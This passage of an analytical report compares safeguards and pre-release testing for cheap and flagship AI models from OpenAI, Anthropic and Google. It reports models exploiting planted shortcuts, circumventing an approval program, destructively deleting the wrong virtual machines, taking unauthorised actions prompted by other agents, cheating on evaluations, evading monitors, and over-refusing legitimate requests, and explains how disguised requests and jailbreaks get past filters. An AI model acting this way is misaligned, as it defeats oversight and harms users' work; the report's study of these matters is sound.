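where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and p a score between 0 and 1. Take an invented model with only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1.5, 0.5, 2) and b = −2. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, subtracting 2 leaves 1.5, and the score is about 0.82. If the operator has set the limit at 0.7, the system pauses the answer. (OpenAI's classifiers may well be more complicated.)

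This method can catch requests that a text filter misses. If an attacker replaces the name of a pathogen with a code word, the model has to infer its meaning before it can help, and the real subject may be detectable in its activations. The classifier also adds very little computation, because the model has already produced the activations and classifying them takes only a few thousand more multiplications, compared with the billions that go into each token.

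Running costs are therefore unlikely to be why OpenAI left Luna out. Development costs are a more plausible reason, because activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one. But OpenAI did this for Sol, which it replaced about as often as Luna in 2026.

The more likely reason is Luna's weaker cyber ability. OpenAI names Sol and Terra as models that can find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits (programs or techniques that use a software flaw to break into a system), and doesn't mention Luna. Although Luna lacks the newest layer of protection, its remaining layers are similar to those on GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's flagship only a few months earlier. Luna's text classifiers are an updated version of the ones on that model.

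### Refusals and skill

The scores below come from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests of the models without the monitor, so they are useful mainly for comparing tiers. A score of 0.943 means 94.3 per cent of results were acceptable.

| Test, July 2026 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing severe biology requests | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| Safe answers on cybersecurity, from real use | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
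| Safe answers on violent crime | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Asking before a financial transaction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Resisting prompt injection in searches and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Avoiding data overwrites | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Finishing the task without overwriting data | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Avoiding gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |

The smaller models refuse forbidden requests about as well as the flagship. The three tiers score within one percentage point of each other on severe biology and cybersecurity, and Luna scores slightly above Sol on both. Luna is also no more likely than Sol to refuse harmless biology questions, so its scores don't come from refusing everything. A small model can evidently learn to recognise and refuse a forbidden request, and to follow simple rules such as asking the user before making a payment.

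Avoiding data overwrites is harder, and Luna failed a test of it in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for Sol. In the test, the model has to finish a task without destroying changes that somebody else makes to the same files while it works. It must detect the conflict, keep track of who changed what and find another way to do the job. OpenAI says its larger models generally do better on complex tasks of this kind. A customer who saves money by using Luna as a coding agent therefore takes on a higher risk of losing data, even though Luna's refusals are as good as Sol's.

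Resistance to prompt injection is less closely related to model size. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or another outside source to make the model abandon the user's task. Luna was slightly worse than Sol at ignoring such instructions, but Terra was better than both.

The gore scores are only weak evidence of a decline with size. The score of each of the seven models in that comparison is a whole number of 65ths, which suggests that the test had 65 prompts. If so, Luna failed on 27 and Sol on 19. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven.

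The order also reversed within a month. In the August versions for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Luna outscored Sol on both gore (0.865 to 0.765) and sexual content (0.974 to 0.914). OpenAI ran those tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use ChatGPT that way. For this kind of content, how a lab trains a particular version seems to matter more than the model's size.

Factual accuracy depends more on size. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default, August's Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors on each of three sets of difficult prompts. Luna matched that on the set of medical, legal and financial questions but made only about 30 per cent fewer errors on the other two. If both reductions are measured from the same error rate, Luna made about 1.75 times as many errors as Sol on those two sets (0.7 / 0.4). On HealthBench Professional, which tests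 answers to questions from clinicians, August's Luna scored 44.1 and Sol 54.0.

Such gaps can close. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol both scored 60.8 on the same health test in September, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July.

A weaker model is sometimes safer. OpenAI gave its models hacking exercises that were nearly impossible to solve honestly, and planted a shortcut that the models were not supposed to use. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 59.6 per cent of cases and succeeded in 53.0 per cent. Luna tried in 19.7 per cent and succeeded in 9.9 per cent. Luna also tried less often to get around a separate program that had refused to approve one of its commands (4.3 per cent of runs, against 7.3 per cent for Sol). OpenAI suspects that Sol oversteps its instructions partly because it is so persistent, and a small model may give up sooner.

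### Retrying a blocked request

OpenAI's stricter cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. They also hindered legitimate users, so ChatGPT and Codex offer to send a blocked prompt to a less capable model.

This is a sensible remedy for a programmer whose harmless question triggered the filter, since the weaker model can probably answer it, and its refusal training and monitoring still apply. An attacker would get a model, presumably Luna or an older one, that may have fewer layers of protection but is also less useful for an attack.

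Whether this trade is safe depends on how much ability the request needs. Planning a long intrusion into a well-protected network takes a very capable model, so passing one step to Luna shouldn't help the attacker much. The trade is harder to justify for requests that only need knowledge both models have. OpenAI introduces the option in its discussion of cyber safeguards, where the capability gap between its tiers is large.

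### Has Luna gained the missing layer?

GPT-6 Luna probably still has no activation classifiers. When OpenAI carried the GPT-5.6 safeguards over to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it didn't mention activation classifiers for Luna separately.

The model itself became much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI collected prompts that had worked on earlier GPT models, written by attacking models including one called GPT-Red. It then measured how often each new model refused those prompts.

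| Attacks resisted, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-6 Luna resisted far more of these attacks than the flagship of two months earlier, but the comparison exaggerates the progress because OpenAI selected the prompts for their success against older models. Comparing models within the GPT-6 family is more informative. On severe biology, the attacks succeeded in 1.8 per cent of cases against Astra, 18.7 per cent against Sol and 27.0 per cent against Luna, 15 times Astra's rate.

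GPT-6 Luna still refuses 98.5 per cent of severe biology requests in OpenAI's ordinary refusal test. It therefore refuses direct requests nearly as reliably as Astra, but it does much worse when someone skilfully disguises the request. In cybersecurity, however, Luna resisted more attacks than Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

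The lack of activation classifiers on GPT-6 Luna therefore matters more, because they are most useful when the model is about to answer a disguised harmful request, which happens more often with Luna than with GPT-6 Sol. Luna still has the two-stage monitor as a backstop. If the monitor missed 5.2 per cent of these biology cases, as it did in July's test, and its misses were independent of the model's, about 1.4 per cent of severe biology attacks would get past both Luna and the monitor (0.27 × 0.052). The same calculation gives 1.0 per cent for Sol, before subtracting any attacks its activation classifiers stop. Both figures are rough, because an attack that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past the monitor too.

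The gap in safeguards between Luna and the flagship has meanwhile grown. GPT-6 Sol and Luna launched without Astra's monitor for harmful actions that nobody requested. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now monitors "frontier models" in most internal and external settings, though "frontier models" may or may not include Luna.

### A cheaper model with the flagship's protection

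GPT-6.1 Terra shows that a fairly cheap model can have the full set of safeguards. OpenAI released it in October at $1 for input and $5 for output, slightly less than it charged for GPT-5.6 Luna in early July and a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's token price. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI rates Terra Critical in cybersecurity and has kept the protections it built for Astra.

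This is the best evidence that OpenAI applies its tailoring principle in both directions. When Terra, a cheaper model, reached the higher threshold, OpenAI gave it the stronger safeguards. But Terra isn't the cheapest tier, and OpenAI released it to paying users and developers, not to free users.

According to OpenAI figures reported by BleepingComputer and relayed in IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, Terra received 22 flags for serious misbehaviour in 48,690 simulated tasks, 64 per cent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's monitors flagged Terra more often than GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra for less serious problems, such as hiding uncertainty, taking destructive actions and getting around restrictions.

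In a test where the model came across messages from other AI agents, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 1.25 per cent of runs, which would be one run in 80. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that smaller models are generally worse at this. In what appears to be the same test a month earlier, GPT-6 Luna took no unauthorised actions, while GPT-6 Sol took them in 11 per cent of the runs in which it found the messages.

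### What monitoring costs on a cheap model

Some safeguards cost nearly the same per token whichever model they protect, so they make up a much larger share of the cost of running a cheap model.

The second-stage monitor resembles a model built on gpt-oss, so the hosted price of gpt-oss in May, $0.15 per million input tokens, is a rough guide to its running cost, though OpenAI's own cost may differ. At that price, monitoring everything Luna's customers send would cost one and a half times the $0.10 per million tokens that OpenAI earns from the input. If the fast classifier passed on only 2 per cent of the text, the cost would fall to 3 per cent of that revenue.

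The two-stage design is therefore affordable even on Luna. Astra's monitor for unrequested actions is harder to make cheaper, because it covers every request where the model uses tools. OpenAI acknowledges that it takes "significant compute". Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens, so a monitor costing $0.15 per million would add 1.5 per cent to the price. On GPT-6.1 Terra it would add 15 per cent. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI would have to raise the price, accept a loss on some work or build a much cheaper monitor.

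Price cuts can make new safeguards harder to extend to the cheap tier because they leave less revenue per token to pay for monitoring. OpenAI halved Luna's input price in September. There is no evidence that the cut decided which safeguards Luna received, and activation classifiers, the layer it lacks, are among the cheapest to run.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic made a similar distinction when it released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. At the time, it assigned models AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous their abilities could be. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had the stricter ASL-3 protections, which include real-time classifiers for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged that Haiku 4.5 posed only limited risks in this area and released it under ASL-2.

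In the same launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 had a significantly lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour than either of those larger models. The result came from an automated assessment of behaviour such as deceiving users or going along with harmful instructions. By that measure Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's safest model to date, even though it had weaker system-level safeguards than the larger models. But a good alignment score doesn't replace a classifier, because it is weak evidence of how the model responds to a determined attacker who wants weapons information.

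Anthropic has since brought Haiku's safeguards closer to those on its larger models. Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, has the same biology safeguards as Sonnet 5.5. Its cyber safeguards are stricter than those on Haiku 4.5 but looser than those on Anthropic's other recent models. OpenAI doesn't use activation classifiers on Luna for either biology or cybersecurity.

Google's best-known safety problem with a cheap model was a decline from one version to the next. In spring 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1 per cent on text prompts and 9.6 per cent on prompts with images. Google attributed part of the increase to false alarms in its automated grading, but acknowledged that the new model sometimes produced forbidden content when a user explicitly asked for it, because it followed instructions more faithfully.

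That result is mainly a reminder that a cheap tier can become more capable and less safe in the same release. The comparison was with an older Flash, so it doesn't show that Flash was less safe than Google's larger models.

### Does a weaker model need less protection?

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on proportionality, the idea that safeguards should match what a model can do. Safeguards block some legitimate work, slow down answers, and take up computing power and staff time. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, a weapons filter mostly gets in the way of legitimate users such as biology students, and engineers could do more good by improving the filter on a model that can.

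A simple formula shows when the argument works. Let a be the number of serious attempts at misuse, b the share that the safeguards block, and h the chance that the help that gets through leads to harm. The expected harm from one model is then

a × (1 − b) × h.

Suppose that the flagship's safeguards block 99 per cent of attempts, and that the lab wants the cheap model to cause no more harm than the flagship. These are invented examples:

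| Cheap model's help, compared with the flagship's | Attempts, compared with the flagship | Share the cheap model can let through |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as dangerous | The same | 10% |
| A tenth as dangerous | Five times as many | 2% |
| Half as dangerous | Five times as many | 0.4% |

In the last row, the cheap model needs stronger protection than the flagship, although it is only half as dangerous. Proportionality is a sound principle, but it requires a lab to consider both how capable a model is and how many people will try to misuse it. OpenAI partly meets this requirement in its November statement, which says it judges whether protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access".

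A cheap tier has far more users than the flagship, particularly when it is the free default, but not necessarily more serious attackers. Someone planning a major cyberattack can afford the flagship and will probably prefer it. A thousand jailbreak attempts, each with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, cost about 60 cents on GPT-6 Luna and $60 on GPT-6 Astra at its launch price, and neither sum would stop a serious criminal. Account bans are a bigger obstacle, and they apply to Luna too. The number of users matters more for casual misuse, where people use whatever is free.

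The capability gap also varies a great deal by subject, and GPT-6 Luna is far behind the larger models in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's test of whether a model can write working exploits for recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded in up to 31.5 per cent of cases, Sol in 5.5 per cent and Luna in none. These results make lighter cyber safeguards on Luna easy to defend.

The gap is much smaller in biology. The table shows the two models' results on the tests OpenAI uses as indicators of High capability.

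| Biology test | Indicator for High | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Solving problems in other laboratory work | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Practical know-how and troubleshooting | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |

Luna passes the same two indicators as Sol and scores only 1.5 points lower on virology, though it is clearly weaker on the other three tests. Test scores also don't measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Still, a small difference in ability is a poor reason to leave Luna without a biology safeguard that Sol has, particularly when more biology jailbreaks succeed against Luna. Anthropic's decision to give Haiku 5.5 the same biology protection as Sonnet 5.5 fits this evidence better.

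Cheap models also catch up quickly. GPT-6.1 Terra reached the Critical cyber threshold less than two months after Astra, the first OpenAI model to do so. A lab that sets safeguards by price tier will soon have capable models with outdated protection. Tying safeguards to fixed capability thresholds avoids this, if the lab tests each new cheap model well enough to notice when it crosses one. If a future Luna reaches Critical, OpenAI would need much stronger safeguards under its own approach, on a model that may cost ten cents per million input tokens.

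Matching safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities helps least with harms that don't depend on those capabilities. OpenAI's framework covers only risks that meet five conditions, including being severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It doesn't cover bad medical advice, emotional dependence or a clumsy reply to someone in crisis. A less capable model can still cause these harms, and may cause more of them.

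OpenAI addresses many of these harms through ChatGPT, so the protections reach free users too. It estimates which users are under 18, restricts sexual content and gore for them, gives parents controls, and reminds teenagers to take breaks. A company that builds its own product on Luna does not automatically get the age estimates or parental controls. The models' own scores on teen safety were also close. On difficult prompts about eating disorders, August's Luna scored 0.810 and Sol 0.808, so both failed on nearly one prompt in five.

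Even a very low failure rate can affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimated from past conversations that about 0.02 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break the rules on mental health before any outside filter acted. It made no such estimate for Luna. If the same rate applied to all of ChatGPT, and each of its 1 billion weekly users sent only one message a week, about 200,000 replies a week would break those rules.

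## Are small models tested as thoroughly before release?

Small models get most of the automated tests that the flagship gets, but few of the slower and more expensive ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published refusal, prompt-injection and basic biology and hacking results for all three models, but the outside assessments of capability or alignment that it reported were all of the flagship, Sol. Anthropic tests Haiku's behaviour much as it tests that of its larger models, but tests Haiku less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. This is often reasonable, because a larger model's results can show that a smaller one is too weak to be dangerous, though they can't show that it behaves well.

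### Three ways to clear a small model

A lab can fully evaluate the small model itself. OpenAI did this with o3-mini in January 2025. It released o3-mini before the larger o3, so it had no published o3 results to rely on. It ran its dangerous-capability tests on o3-mini and published a separate system card for it.

A rule-out test is narrower. The lab picks a threshold and runs enough tests to show that the model falls clearly short of it. The lab can stop testing if the model scores low enough; otherwise it needs to test further or add stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on the basis of a rule-out test.

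The method that takes the least work is to rely on a larger model's results. OpenAI tested whether Sol had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by having it spend several days at a time searching for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol didn't produce a working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI then applied this result to Terra and Luna, because both had done worse than Sol on easier hacking tests.

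### What OpenAI tested on Luna

Terra and Luna were the first smaller OpenAI models to receive a High rating in any category. The table shows which results OpenAI published for each model in the GPT-5.6 system card. A "no" means OpenAI published no result, though it may have run the test.

| Test, July 2026 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, in text and images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
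| Prompt injection and data overwrites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long simulated conversations about mental health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology and hacking tests for High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology and hacking tests for Critical | Yes | No | No |
| Deployment simulation | Yes | No | No |
| Chain-of-thought monitorability | Yes | No | No |
| Chain-of-thought controllability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside tests of capability and alignment | Yes | No | No |

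Deployment simulation forecasts how a model will behave with real users. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, has the new model rewrite the final answer, and uses an automated grader to count the answers that break OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misreporting finished work. OpenAI said it was still expanding the technique and had used it only on Sol for this card.

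OpenAI also forecast Sol's behavior by simulating its own staff's coding work. In the simulation, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. During internal use, Sol once couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them. OpenAI published no comparable forecast for Luna, which it also sells for coding.

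Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading the first model's reasoning. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. Sol's average was similar to GPT-5.5's. The UK AI Security Institute found that monitors were much less reliable when they saw Sol's actions but not its reasoning, so it would be useful to know how readable Luna's reasoning is.

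A related test measures whether a model can change its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded in 1.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Terra's ability was about as low as that of earlier models. Sol's result would therefore have been a poor predictor of Terra's, and OpenAI didn't run the test on Luna.

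Outside testers concentrated on Sol too. SecureBio, a non-profit, assessed its biology skills, while the security company Irregular and the UK institute assessed its hacking. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. The research group METR measured how long a software task Sol could complete, but Sol cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result reliable. Four private organisations and the UK institute also attacked the safeguards, though OpenAI doesn't specify which of the three models they tested. Anything they found in the shared monitor would also apply to Luna. But if they attacked only Sol, they faced activation classifiers that Luna doesn't have.

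Outside comparisons of labs also tend to focus on the larger models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists eight main models, one per company. They include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none is a cheap-tier model.

The lack of outside tests for Luna matters less for hacking than for alignment. On OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, Luna did better than GPT-5.4 but worse than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for Sol, so Luna would probably have managed two or fewer. There is no similar ranking from which to estimate how often Luna would sabotage a task or mislead a user.

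### How Anthropic cleared Haiku

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which consists of ordinary measures such as refusal training and usage rules. It released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under the stricter ASL-3, which adds filters for weapons requests and stronger defences against theft of the model weights.

Anthropic ran automated biology and autonomy tests to check whether Haiku needed ASL-3 too, according to the model's *System Card* (2025). Haiku performed about as well as Sonnet 4, an ASL-2 model, and stayed well below the ASL-3 thresholds.

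Anthropic had done much more testing on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 earlier that year. Stafforini's *System card* lists trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire bioweapons, tests by human experts, and long virology tasks. After these tests, Anthropic still couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards.

The automated shortcut works because a model that can't answer written questions about laboratory work is unlikely to coach a beginner through it. The main danger is that the test can underestimate a model that refuses questions, since it may still know the answers. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 scored 65 per cent, but 83.8 per cent if refusals counted as correct. The indicator for High was 80 per cent, so a lab that relied on the lower score could have cleared the model by mistake.

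Anthropic did run its standard behaviour tests on Haiku 4.5, including conversations of up to 15 turns in which a simulated user tried to obtain harmful material. Haiku 4.5 failed at most 5 per cent of the time in any category, compared with up to 25 per cent for Haiku 3.5. The tests also revealed a weakness that a capability test would have missed. Haiku 4.5 occasionally gave general information in reply to harmful questions about biological and radiological weapons, apparently because it assumed an academic purpose. In an example that Anthropic gives, Haiku 3.5 had refused.

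Some gaps in a small model's card are unrelated to its price. Anthropic left out the full results of staged scenarios that check whether a model will commit blackmail or worse, because Haiku 4.5 often recognised them as tests. Anthropic had the same problem with the larger Sonnet 4.5, according to the passage Willison (2025) quotes.

For Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, Anthropic used two newer thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1, based on four automated tests. It skipped the studies with experts and human participants because the model is "not at the frontier". Skipping them saved effort at little risk, since Haiku gets the CB-1 safeguards anyway and more thorough tests could only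 have shown that it didn't need them.

Anthropic's larger models hadn't reached the CB-2 or autonomy thresholds, so the company concluded that the weaker Haiku 5.5 hadn't either. An error here would be more serious, because Haiku would then lack safeguards it needed.

Anthropic tested alignment separately, on the grounds that a less capable model can still act in ways the company didn't intend. In one test, Haiku 5.5 had to carry out a harmful side task during its normal work without alerting a monitor. When the monitor couldn't read the models' reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 5.5. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

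Anthropic also measured hacking ability directly. A pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3 per cent of a set of multi-stage attack challenges, compared with 46.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). The behaviour tests again showed a problem specific to Haiku 5.5, which did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about weapons when developers used it without a system prompt (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave).

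Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 assesses the model partly by comparing it with the more capable Fable 5. Such comparisons only work if the more capable model has been thoroughly tested. Anthropic reports that METR, an outside organization, tested Mythos 5, the company's most capable model when it was released. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the reasoning for Opus 5 provided that its lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. He is less happy that the autonomy tests have become saturated. Recent models all score near the maximum, so the tests can't confirm that the smaller model is weaker.

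### GPT-4.1

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers, along with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are voluntary but are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was less intelligent than o3. That month, OpenAI also published a web page with safety test results for its models.

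Heidecke's argument is a good one for dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI had tested o3 and published its system card. The card came out two days after GPT-4.1, however, so nobody outside the company could compare the models on launch day. And o3's results couldn't show how GPT-4.1 would behave. Within days, the AI researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after further training on insecure code, gave malicious answers more often than GPT-4o did after the same training. The security company SplxAI found that GPT-4.1 strayed from its instructions and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. Evans's result depended on the extra training, so it has little bearing on ordinary use, but findings like SplxAI's belong in a system card.

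The omission also affected ChatGPT users who had never heard of GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini there that May. OpenAI has since disclosed more about its cheap models, and Luna had published results from the day it was released.

### The labs' own rules

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework the day after it released GPT-4.1. The revised version, which it still applied to GPT-5.6, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers distilled models and small updates only if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI needs some tests to notice such an increase, so in practice the rule requires quick automated tests of a small model, and slower tests only if the quick ones show an unexpected increase.

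Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to hugobowne, in *Section 2*, the new policy focuses less on whether a model passes a particular threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports on its whole range of models. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must also discuss how that model affects the previous report. A new Haiku will rarely meet that condition, so Anthropic's tests of Haiku 5.5 probably went further than this rule required.

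Whether a commitment covers a small model can depend on a single word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 first described an earlier commitment as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The card's list of changes shows that Anthropic corrected this on 10 February 2026 to "all future frontier models", the commitment's original wording. A future Haiku could therefore surpass Opus 4.5 and still fall outside the commitment if Anthropic didn't regard it as a frontier model.

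Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concentrates on the company's most powerful models and sets alert thresholds below the dangerous levels to give Google time to react. Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family covers both Pro and Flash, but its dangerous-capability test results are for Pro. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Luna's Critical threshold.

All three policies base their testing requirements mainly on a model's capability. None clearly requires more tests when a weak model becomes the default for hundreds of millions of people, although its ordinary failures then affect far more users.

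### The law

Laws on advanced AI mostly decide which models to cover by how much computation went into training. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each training token. An invented small model with 20 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

A hypothetical flagship with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 50 times as many as the small model. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training would cost about $3.3 million for the small model and about $167 million for the flagship.

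| Law | Models covered | Invented flagship | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | Covered | Not covered unless chosen |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Covered | Not covered at this cost |

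The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, has a lighter route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk. The company then doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

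Under the code, a company therefore can't assume that a smaller model is safe just because the larger one was. Haiku 5.5 scores lower than Opus 5.5 on most tests, but Anthropic would still have to compare how the two behave. If OpenAI used this route for Luna, it would have to explain why the lack of activation classifiers doesn't increase the risk.

California's law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. When a developer modifies an earlier model, the computation used to train that earlier model counts towards whether the modified version is a frontier model. A small model made by cutting down a lab's flagship would probably be covered, whereas one trained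 from scratch on the flagship's answers probably would not, even if the two were equally capable.

New York legislators tried to close this gap with a clause on distillation. The clause would not cover the hypothetical small model, because it costs too little, but would cover one that cost twice as much. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the final definition leaves out distilled models, New York will have the same gap as California.

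### When can a small model borrow a larger one's results?

Relying on a larger model's test results is usually sound for dangerous capabilities. A small model trained on the same data as the larger one, or on the larger one's answers, has little chance to learn a skill the larger one lacks. If Sol can't break into well-protected software after several days, the smaller Luna almost certainly can't either.

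The larger model needs to be recent, though. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5, a larger model only three months older, on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Sonnet 5's results would therefore have underestimated Haiku's ability.

A small model can also outperform larger ones on a specialised task. Haiku 5.5 predicted some properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though it struggled to design new sequences. Relying on a larger model's results is safer when that model scores far below the threshold. In OpenAI's three biology tests for Critical, Sol scored 7.6 per cent against an indicator of 30 per cent for predicting which proteins bind, and 13.7 per cent against 90 per cent for designing DNA. On predicting how well variants of a virus shell package, it scored 0.529 against 0.600.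 A slightly better result on that last test would have reached the indicator, so a separate score for Luna would have been useful.

Price can weaken the argument as well, because an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheap model. Suppose that Sol succeeds at a task in 10 per cent of attempts and Luna in 1 per cent. After the July price cut, Luna cost a twenty-fifth as much per token. For the price of one attempt with Sol, the attacker could make 25 with Luna, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

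1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 0.22,

or more than twice Sol's chance. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally long, and that the attacker can easily recognise a success. It makes no difference to tasks that Luna can never do. For the others, labs should compare models at equal cost as well as per attempt.

None of this applies to alignment, refusals or resistance to attack, which depend on how each model was trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes a model that didn't advance the company's capability frontier but had a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnets, although Anthropic still rated that risk very low. In OpenAI's long simulated conversations about self-harm, 14.4 per cent of Sol's messages broke the rules, compared with 9.5 per cent of Luna's and 5.3 per cent of Terra's, so using Sol's score for the smaller models would have made them look worse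 than they were. With prompt injection, Anthropic would have underestimated the risk to Haiku 5.5 if it had relied on the result for Opus 5.5. Attackers with 15 attempts had a 7.1 per cent chance of success against Haiku and a 1.0 per cent chance against Opus.

Behaviour tests are also relatively cheap to repeat on a small model, so cost is a weak reason to leave them out. Suppose Luna breaks a rule in 0.02 per cent of replies, the rate OpenAI forecast for Sol's replies on mental health. In 500,000 simulated replies, OpenAI would expect about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10 per cent of its value. If each reply took 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, generating them all would cost $2,500 at Luna's original price. Automated grading would add to this, perhaps by several times that amount. OpenAI made Luna the default for free users a month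 after it published the card, so such a forecast would have been more useful for Luna than for any other GPT-5.6 model.

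## What protection remains once the weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, only the protections built into the model remain. For gpt-oss, these are filtered training data and trained refusals, and skilled users can remove the refusals with further training. OpenAI therefore justified publishing gpt-oss with tests suggesting that the model was too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards. Those tests date from August 2025, and their conclusion doesn't extend to more capable models.

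### What stays with the files?

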